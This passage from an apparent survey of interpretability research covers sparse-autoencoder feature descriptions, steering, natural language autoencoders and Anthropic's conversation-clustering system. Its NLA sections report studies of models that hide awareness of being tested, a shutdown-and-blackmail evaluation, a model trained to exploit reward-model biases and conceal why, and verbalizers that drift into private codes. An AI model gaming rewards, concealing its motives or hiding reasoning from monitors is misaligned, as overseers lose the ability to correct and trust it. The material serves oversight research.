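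One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but is described only as "belt". Its responsiveness and purity are high, but its clarity is low. This is probably because the natural texts contained few other uses of the word, whereas an AI writing about belts will mostly write about clothing. Clarity can therefore show that a description is too broad even when natural text contains no hard negatives.

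Puri and colleagues applied the measures to 1,000 random features from one layer of each model they studied. The figures below are averages for Gemma 2 2B and an SAE of 16,000 features:

| Feature and description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, the team's own descriptions | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE features, the team's own descriptions | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.16–0.21 |
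| SAE features, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17–0.21 |
| SAE features, from promoted tokens | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

A range in the table means that the paper reports different faithfulness values for what appear to be the same descriptions, so small differences on this measure probably mean little.

SAE features had higher purity than neurons but lower clarity. Many descriptions of SAE features were close to the right concept but not exact enough to produce activating text. Clarity was even lower, at 0.29, for Neuronpedia's descriptions of a larger SAE with 65,000 features. A larger SAE may split concepts more finely, making the exact concept harder to put into words.

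Neurons had almost no faithfulness, which fits with Huang and colleagues finding no GPT-2 neuron that changed behaviour as expected. But the comparison favours SAE features because the team changed the two kinds of activation differently. They multiplied each neuron's current activation by various factors, which does little if the neuron is nearly off. For SAE features, they used multiples of the highest activation in the dataset.

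Improving the input-based descriptions didn't raise faithfulness. Replacing Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o as the explainer raised clarity from 0.50 to 0.61 but left faithfulness at 0.17. A high simulation score also didn't guarantee good results on other measures. Among public descriptions of Llama 3.1 neurons, the 10% with the best simulation scores had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and lower purity.

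### An agent that describes both ends

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent called DAFI that writes three descriptions of each SAE feature: what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two are connected. It can probe the model with chosen words, steer the feature in texts where it fires, and revise any description that fails, for up to ten rounds.

Each description has its own score:

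- The input score is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many texts that fit the description activate the feature, and how many hard negatives don't.
- The output score rewards a description for covering promoted tokens and penalises it for covering suppressed ones. If the promoted tokens' logits rise by 10 in total, the description covers 7 of that, and it wrongly covers suppressed tokens whose logits fall by 1, the score is (7 − 1)/10 = 0.6.
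- The functional score is an AI judge's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the evidence supports the proposed connection.

On 100 Gemma 2 2B features, DAFI's input score was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, and its output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. Some of the gain is expected because DAFI revises its descriptions to raise these scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also judged the descriptions it wrote. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged them again, its judgments matched 87.1% of the pass decisions on outputs and 80.4% on the connection.

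The team then took the 215 features, out of 250, whose input and output descriptions had both passed, and sorted them by how the two were related:

| Relation | Share | Fires on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: the same core concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Shift: different concepts with a supported link | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
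| Break: no established link | 7.0% | "Progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

Two researchers with experience of SAEs checked 40 of the features without seeing the system's scores or each other's answers. They rated how plausible the connections were, and their ratings correlated at 0.87 with each other and at 0.81 and 0.78 with the functional score. Their pass decisions matched the system's for 95% and 92.5% of the features.

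They agreed less on the relation itself, choosing the same label for 70% of features. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.58. Equivalent and Shift do seem hard to tell apart. The team labels a feature that fires on legal citations and promotes "statutes" and "enacted" as Shift, but labels the masonry feature as Equivalent.

The share of Breaks may also be too low. A functional description can pass only if it establishes a clear connection, so the agent keeps looking for one and gets no credit for correctly reporting that there is none. The finding that many features differ between input and output is better supported than the exact percentages, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found clearly similar descriptions in fewer than half of their cases.

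### Description scores and steering

If input descriptions often miss a feature's effect, description scores should only weakly predict how well steering works. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six sparsity levels. The description score was the share of correct answers in a detection test. For the steering score, another AI gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so text rated 0 for fluency gets 0 overall.

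The two scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.30, which means that for a random pair of the SAEs, the one with the better description score also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and disappeared in the least sparse ones. Because each data point is a whole SAE, the study can't show whether a better-described feature steers better than others in the same SAE.

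Choosing features by their effect helped much more. Wang and colleagues amplified each feature and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, without using descriptions. On Gemma 2 2B, keeping the features with the largest changes raised the average steering score from 0.13 to 0.33, which is still low on a scale that ends at 2. The method in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reached 0.23. It keeps features whose effect on the output matches the tokens their directions point to.

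The team also reports that the link between description and steering disappears after this selection, with a correlation of −0.07. But that correlation uses each SAE's percentage improvement, not its final steering score. An SAE that starts with a low score can easily improve by a larger percentage, so the result doesn't show that descriptions are irrelevant among the best features.

DAFI's descriptions, which cover effects on the output, helped in selecting features for steering. When an AI judge used them to choose features for 500 concepts, steering was 30.5% better than with Arad's method and 23.2% better than with no selection, averaged over different numbers of features kept. This implies that Arad's method did slightly worse than no selection here, contrary to Wang's result, so the ranking of these methods isn't settled.

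Researchers often skip descriptions and score features by how well their activity tracks a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such scores generally can't determine what an intervention will do. Suppose a model has two internal numbers that are equal on all ordinary text, and its output depends only on the second. Either number predicts the output perfectly, but changing only the first has no effect. Testing on more ordinary text wouldn't reveal this difference, because the two numbers would always be equal.

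Guo and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish". Switching off the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing their main results, but the pattern held across four pairs of models and SAEs. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the features with the top statistical scores weren't the best ones for steering.

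The gradient is a better predictor of a feature's effect on the output. It measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation, and computing it takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. When Guo and colleagues switched off single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of cases where its likelihood changed. Predictions based on how activations and outputs vary together were right in only 17–35% of those cases. This is below chance partly because the team counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and this method often predicted no change for features that were active only earlier in the prompt.

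### Steering into unnatural states

Steering often holds a feature at a value it wouldn't reach on its own in that text. The model may then be in a state that never occurs in normal use, and its output may reveal more about how the model malfunctions than about what the feature usually does.

Guo and colleagues partly support this objection. Their steering edits lay almost entirely outside the range of variation they had observed in the model's activations, but they compared each edit with at most eleven similar prompts. Those prompts can vary in at most ten directions out of thousands, so almost any edit would have looked unusual. Their tests of different steering strengths are more informative. When they pushed a feature by as much as its highest observed activation, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect for nearly every feature. At five times that strength, the effect differed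 from the prediction by more than half for most features. A description based on very strong steering may therefore not hold for the feature's normal range.

Automatic judges may not penalize degenerate text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated their output test on 800 features with KL targets of 0.5 and 1 instead of 0.25 and 0.5. The scores were similar, but the text degenerated more. Their prompt had told the judge to look for matching words and ideas and to ignore the quality of the writing, so broken text full of the right keywords could pass. FADE's faithfulness measure could also reward broken text, because it takes the best result at any strength and doesn't check whether the text makes sense. Wang's steering score guards against this by including fluency, and Arad and colleagues choose the strength that best balances expressing the concept with keeping the text predictable.

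Gentler steering isn't always an option. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) raised the steering strength step by step on features that had already shown some effect on the output. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of these features in layer 20 and 46% in layer 36 still hadn't responded at the highest strength. A correct description of such a feature might help an overseer spot a behaviour, but steering the feature would be a poor way to prevent it.

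The objection is strongest when researchers use steering to explain what a feature does in ordinary text, and it also applies when they edit the text of a natural language autoencoder and convert it back into activations. It matters less to an overseer who plans to use the intervention itself, because the model will then run in the altered state. That overseer needs to test the exact change, at the strength they will use, on the kind of text the model will handle, and check what else it affects. Switching a feature off is usually a milder change than amplifying it, because most SAE features are off most of the time. But the result can still be unusual if the model's other activations fit a text on which the feature would normally fire.

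## Natural language autoencoders and descriptions of single activations

A feature description should hold for every text on which the feature fires. An overseer who wants to know why a model did something odd in one conversation is asking only what the model's activations held at that moment. With SAE features, the overseer has to piece the answer together from many short labels. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which bypasses features and turns all the activations at one token into a few short paragraphs (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

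### Training on reconstruction

An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activations inserted in place of one token, and writes four or five snippets of text. The reconstructor reads only this text and produces a list of numbers that should match the original activations. Training reduces the error

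L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's text, and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The error, ‖h − R(z)‖², is the sum of the squared differences between h and R(z). The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with a lower error more likely.

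Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here, h̄ is the average of h over many texts. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense as a verbalizer because it has never received activations in place of a token, so the team first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read snippets of text and described what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. This initial training typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training to reduce the reconstruction error raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

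The error depends only on the two lists of numbers, so the text between them needn't be true or even readable. The verbalizer could achieve a low error by writing in a code that only the reconstructor can decode, and in some early runs without the warm start, the text did become garbled while the FVE rose. The warm start trains the verbalizer to write in a readable style, and a penalty for departing from that style helps preserve it.

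The verbalizer could also succeed by copying the model's input. Descriptions are too short to hold a long input, but they can quote the end of it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on only the last 12 tokens of the input, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A short quotation can evidently score in the same range as a full description, though the comparison is rough because Anthropic's NLAs are for other models.

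### Checking the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by altering the descriptions before the reconstructor read them. Shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the loss didn't grow over training. Any such code therefore doesn't depend on exact wording or order, but the test can't rule out one that works through meaning. For example, if the verbalizer always wrote "dog" for texts about cats, the reconstructor could learn to decode it, and might decode "chien" just as well.

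Descriptions became more informative during training, as measured by five tests with known answers, such as working out a user's occupation from context. Some gains were small. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The descriptions' writing quality declined steadily over the same period.

The most serious problem is confabulation, in which the verbalizer makes false claims about the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean history, one description cited the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about broad themes are more reliable than claims about details. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, give Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

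Claims that recur at several of the last ten tokens are also more likely to be true than claims that appear once. But repetition is weaker confirmation than it seems, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, so the same mistake can recur. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims. The team recommends reading NLA text for its themes and using other methods to confirm any hypotheses it suggests.

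That procedure worked well in one investigation. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The team looked for a cause and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

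The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by editing it. Opus 4.6 followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one ending in "rabbit", and the NLA's text at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The new line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and some of the other completions were garbled.

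In a second experiment, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme experiment, where an edit containing "mouse" might just promote that word. But the behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

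### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A safety test reveals little about ordinary use if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also recognise one without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

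To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had an AI grade whether the NLA's description of each token referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions did. The grader agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its responses. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

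Nobody can observe directly whether the model treats a situation as a test, so the team checked whether the measure moved as expected under three conditions:

- Real use instead of evaluations. The measure flagged under 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai and 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts.
- Steering. The team computed a direction from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and a matched control prompt. Steering towards it raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it.
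- More realistic prompts. After Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same on each, although several differences were within the noise.

The 5% threshold is based on the coding transcripts, of which 2 of 50 (4%) were flagged. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so evaluations just above 5% deserve little weight. The 26% rate on SWE-bench Verified is much harder to attribute to noise.

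The percentages also aren't calibrated. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test, or even that it recognises a test in a fifth of transcripts. One flagged description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, so the result is very sensitive to the grader's errors. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, independently of one another, it would flag about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of transcripts in which the model was unaware of a test. Sampling can also miss real cases. On the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens seldom fell near the mention. The team therefore recommends comparing rates between evaluations or conditions, and not reading them as absolute levels.

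Even the comparisons do not establish what the measure detects. Both flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA had detected a topic the model was discussing. Šekrst and Geld, whose philosophical critique *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* supplied the definition of faithfulness, object that a state recording how artificial a prompt looks would respond to these conditions in the same way as a belief about being tested. Formatting alone does not explain the steering result as easily, because the control prompt was matched. But that result may show only that the verbalizer recognises the concept of testing when the activations contain it, not that the model believes it is being tested.

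### An audit of a misaligned model

The second use has a known answer, because Anthropic had earlier trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

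An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the root cause, which was that the model had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon and was exploiting them. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAE features didn't reliably help in any version of the audit. They included a feature for chocolate in recipes, which pointed to a single quirk, but none for biases in reward models. In a typical successful run, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found NLA text describing it as an example of known reward model biases.

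The NLA still failed in at least 85% of these runs, and it didn't significantly increase the number of individual quirks the auditor found. It didn't help when the auditor could search the pretraining data alone, because a search for "reward model" found the invented documents almost immediately. Results also depended on the layer: descriptions from an NLA trained just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only specific biases. The team knew from earlier work where to look, which an auditor of a new model wouldn't know.

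The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights already encoded the content of the invented documents. Its mention of the Oxford study may have come from those weights as well as from the activations it was given. The text helps the auditor either way, but it is weaker evidence that the misaligned model was using this knowledge at that token.

An auditor will often have a fine-tuned model and an NLA trained on the original model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's released NLAs worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of four open models, and that reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only in the largest. They also subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. For most models trained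 to hide a secret word, the description included that word. On models that narrow training had made broadly misaligned, the method did better than a baseline without access to the activations but worse than the best specialised methods.

However, when *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied unchanged verbalizers to 12 fine-tuned models with secret words, the descriptions named the word at only 14% to 27% of token positions. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical. The amount of text required also rules out using NLAs to monitor every token while a model trains.

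### Identifying an activation without describing it truly

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. They imagine a two-part description of a state that is active on apologetic words such as "sorry". The first part names those words, and the second explains the state as the model's decision to break bad news gently. If the reconstructor needs only the first part, deleting the second wouldn't change the score. Replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. A true and a false account of what the state does can therefore score equally well.

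An intervention could separate them, because they predict different behaviour when someone changes the state. Anthropic's team used independent methods in its case studies. But overseers most want NLAs for finding hidden goals, strategic deception and unspoken awareness of tests, and in a production model there may be no independent answer to check against. Šekrst and Geld therefore propose labelling claims about what a state does separately from claims that identify it, and treating claims about what it does as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test. The reconstructor makes this test easier. A researcher can edit the claim, see whether the reconstruction changes and, if it does, steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions.

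Passing that test wouldn't show what kind of state the description refers to. In the reward experiment, steering from "reward" to "penalty" shows that the state affects the choice of number, but a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards one kind of answer could each produce the same result.

Zhang and Turner's experiments suggest that a description can identify an activation even when most of its claims about the input are false. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. For one, Claude wrote ordinary summaries for the warm start. For the other, Claude had instructions to make every statement false:

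| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training on reconstruction barely corrected the second NLA and made the ordinary one less truthful than it was at the start.

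The final paragraph of each description, which usually names the last token, may be part of the explanation. Claude almost always quoted that token correctly, even when told to write falsehoods. An NLA whose warm start contained only these final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. Much of the score may therefore come from information an overseer can already see in the transcript.

Training removed text that was useless for reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner had Claude end every summary with a call to destroy Carthage, the phrase disappeared from the verbalizer's text within 100 training steps. The fixed sentence took up space without carrying information about the activation. Training is less likely to remove false statements that vary with the input, because they can carry such information.

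### Testing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims. The test changes one claim c in a description z to a false alternative, for example "the user is a nurse" to "the user is a teacher", and computes the drop in the reconstruction score r:

Δ(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

The score r is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. If the drop exceeds a threshold, the reconstruction depends on the claim.

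Dingeto applied this to 1,517 specific claims by Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions scored 0.84, but the reconstruction depended on only 2.1% of the claims at a threshold of 0.05, and on 4.2% at a more lenient 0.02. These figures are lower bounds because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. Even if it missed specific claims at the same rate, the 2.1% would rise to only about 7.5%. The score survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist.

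A claim can be false even when the reconstruction depends on it. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose contents were known exactly, and all five standard runs developed private codes. If a verbalizer wrote "apples" whenever a merchant sold salt, the reconstructor could learn that "apples" stands for salt, but a human reader would be misinformed.

To expose such codes, Dingeto had a separately trained reconstructor read the same text. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect. This check can catch codes that survive paraphrasing. The released NLA failed for a different reason. Its activations largely lacked the specific facts stated in the text.

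### Making the model easier to read

Dingeto tried to reward the verbalizer for making claims on which the reconstruction depended. The verbalizer responded by restructuring its sentences, which raised the reward without improving the claims. Dingeto's alternative, called RECAP, trains the model under study instead. During training, simple linear predictors read the model's activations and try to recover chosen facts, such as which of 64 words occurred in the recent text. The model learns to minimise

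L_language + w · L_facts

L_language is the model's usual error in predicting text, L_facts is the predictors' error, and w sets their relative weight. The model so learns to keep the chosen facts in a form that a simple probe can read.

In the artificial scenes, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts almost perfectly, and no private codes appeared. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the share of stated words that occurred rose from 6% to 44–46%. A separate probe distinguished true claims from false ones better than the verbalizer did. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random true claim above a random false one, was 0.96 with RECAP and 0.82 without.

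The probe still had an AUC of 0.95 when Dingeto replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones chosen to best preserve the reconstruction score. For the model without RECAP, the AUC was 0.51, about chance. A reconstruction score would have been a poor safeguard against these edits, because they removed about 87% of the penalty for a false word.

The protection covers only the facts chosen in advance. For other words, the probe did no better with RECAP than without it. RECAP also needs correct answers during training, which are easy to get for words in a text but much harder for deception or awareness of a test. It shows what the activations contain but not what the model uses, and replacing the activations that held the chosen facts barely changed the model's behaviour.

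### Reducing confabulation

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and changed the training objective. They first repeated the standard training on three open models and found that the descriptions contained more false or unsupported claims and more writing defects as reconstruction improved. Zhang and Turner saw a similar decline in plausibility, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs. The three studies used different models, data and judges, so it isn't clear whether larger models avoid the problem.

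Lek and colleagues point out that the standard error can ignore useful information. For activations of length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can reach from a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all activations that fit the description. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing right, left, up and down. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them. But right and left average to zero, just as all four do, so the best possible error is 2 with or without the description. The verbalizer gets no credit for a true and informative statement.

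Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activations along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to identify right as the correct direction. The description now improves the reconstruction, so the verbalizer gets credit for it.

The table compares Anthropic's released NLAs, the team's own standard versions and Flow-NLA. An unsupported claim is one that the source text contradicts or doesn't support. Classification accuracy measures how well an AI can answer questions about the source text using only the description.

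| Model | NLA | Unsupported claims | Writing defects per description | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released | 92.6% | 2.45 | 79.4% |
| | Standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Released | 83.1% | 1.78 | 84.7% |
| | Standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus 8B | Standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
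| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported claims by 9 to 17 percentage points compared with the team's standard versions, but most claims were still unsupported. Classification accuracy hardly changed. The new objective still rewards text that helps recover activations, and it includes no check of the text against the source.

Bazzani and Mossing added such a check for Qwen3-8B. An AI judge compared each description with the input and likely continuations, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. When the team used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer errors, partly because its descriptions became vague. For an announcement by a Korean language programme that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA's description falsely mentioned links to Berkeley and Loyola. The NLA trained with the judge described the text as an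 "academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university.

Using the judge only for a final 50 steps, after 500 steps of ordinary training, worked better. Claims about the input became substantially more accurate, and the judge's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. However, the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. Penalizing false claims may therefore also remove some true but unexpected claims from the descriptions an overseer reads.

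### Tests based on auditing tasks

Bazzani and Mossing's paper also includes three tests that resemble an auditor's work. They check whether NLA text can reveal knowledge the model doesn't report, show whether a misleading hint caused an error, and show whether the model made up a result when a tool was broken.

For the first, the team used about 2,700 documents and asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost all 32 ways of asking, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the documents, so the descriptions conveyed something the model couldn't readily report from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the documents alone, so an overseer with access to a stronger model may gain little from this ability.

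In the hint test, the prompt for Qwen3-8B contains 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. The researchers remove the last mark to find out whether it caused the model's error. A judge must then determine from the NLA's text whether the mark caused the error, over 438 cases of each kind. The fabrication test uses 62 clerical tasks that the model can't complete honestly. Its results varied too much between training runs to rank different NLAs, although the judge wrongly flagged only about 1% of transcripts without a fabrication.

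The team's improved NLA combined the late factuality reward with activations from 28 layers and a summary of activations at earlier tokens. It beat the standard NLA on most tests, but not on hints or authors' ages. Across 12 training runs with four designs, every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. The scores for recognising a book's period and for naming a method the model might have used on a maths problem then fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. A developer who picks the version with the highest FVE could therefore end up with one that is worse for some audits.

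The failure to improve on hints fits a larger study of whether NLA text helps to predict behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours from models' responses to real user prompts and tested their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

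An AI predictor then read a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could consult an NLA, labelled SAE features or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of the three improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. This held for two models under study and for predictors from three companies.

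The tools misled the predictor about as often as they helped it. NLA text usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the resulting behaviour. But it stated the causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

This is consistent with the success in Anthropic's audit, where the auditor had to discover a single fact that training had planted in the model, and a description that merely mentioned "reward model biases" was enough. In Karvonen's test, the predictor could already see the relevant facts in the transcript and needed to know which mattered. An overseer can expect an NLA to help more with finding a concept that is missing from the transcript than with choosing between causes that are visible in it.

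## Anthropic Insights and the labelling of conversation clusters

Users send AI assistants millions of messages a day, more than any team could read, and many contain things the users wouldn't want staff to see. Anthropic therefore has Claude read the conversations, sort them into clusters and label each cluster, and its analysts work from those labels. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) introduced this system as Clio in December 2024, and by August 2026 Anthropic had renamed it Anthropic Insights.

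### From conversations to labels

The process starts with a question, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" A small model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) answers it for every conversation in at most two sentences. It is instructed to leave out personal details and all proper nouns. An embedding model then converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists.

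The k-means algorithm groups the answers. It places k centres among them, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps. For a large dataset, k can be many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues keep the exact values of k secret because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labels each cluster. It reads 50 random answers from the cluster and the 50 answers from other clusters that are closest to its centre, then writes a two-sentence summary and a name of at most ten words. The labeller never reads the conversations, so it can't correct the first model's errors, such as misinterpreting a joke or leaving out half of a long exchange.

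To build the hierarchy, Claude looks at batches of about 40 similar clusters and proposes broader categories. It removes duplicates, assigns every cluster to one category, and renames each category according to the clusters it received. The number of clusters shrinks by about the same factor at each level:

nₗ / nₗ₋₁ = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L − 1))

Here nₗ is the target number of clusters at level l, and L is the number of levels. With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top clusters and three levels, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has 100 clusters.

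The system drops clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Another prompted model rates each remaining label for privacy and removes those that reveal too much. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

### What analysts can see

An analyst sees the cluster names and summaries on a map or in a tree, along with each cluster's size and a breakdown by other attributes, such as the language of the conversation. The conversations themselves stay in a restricted environment, so an analyst who doubts a label can't check it by reading a few conversations from the cluster.

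Anthropic's safety team skips the minimum sizes and the privacy check in its runs, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts and read flagged conversations. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the cluster looked suspicious. Staff investigated, found coordinated abuse and removed the accounts.

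The safety team also compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged each cluster's conversations with how concerning Claude rated them. The two scores had a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed revealed mistakes, such as the classifiers wrongly flagging advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. In both uses the label only had to be good enough to tell staff where to look, whereas an analyst without access to the conversations has to use the label itself as evidence.

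### Labels at three levels

Tamkin and colleagues give examples from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI models:

| User's request | Base label | Middle label | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| List concepts that are real "epistemologically" but not "metaphysically" | Discuss deep philosophical and existential questions about reality and life | Explain and discuss philosophical concepts and existential questions | Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields |
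| Reduce GPU use while fine-tuning a language model | Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation | Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models | Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields |
| Explain why a crew in a Roblox game would want ranked matches when top crews are online | Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings | Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies | Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment |

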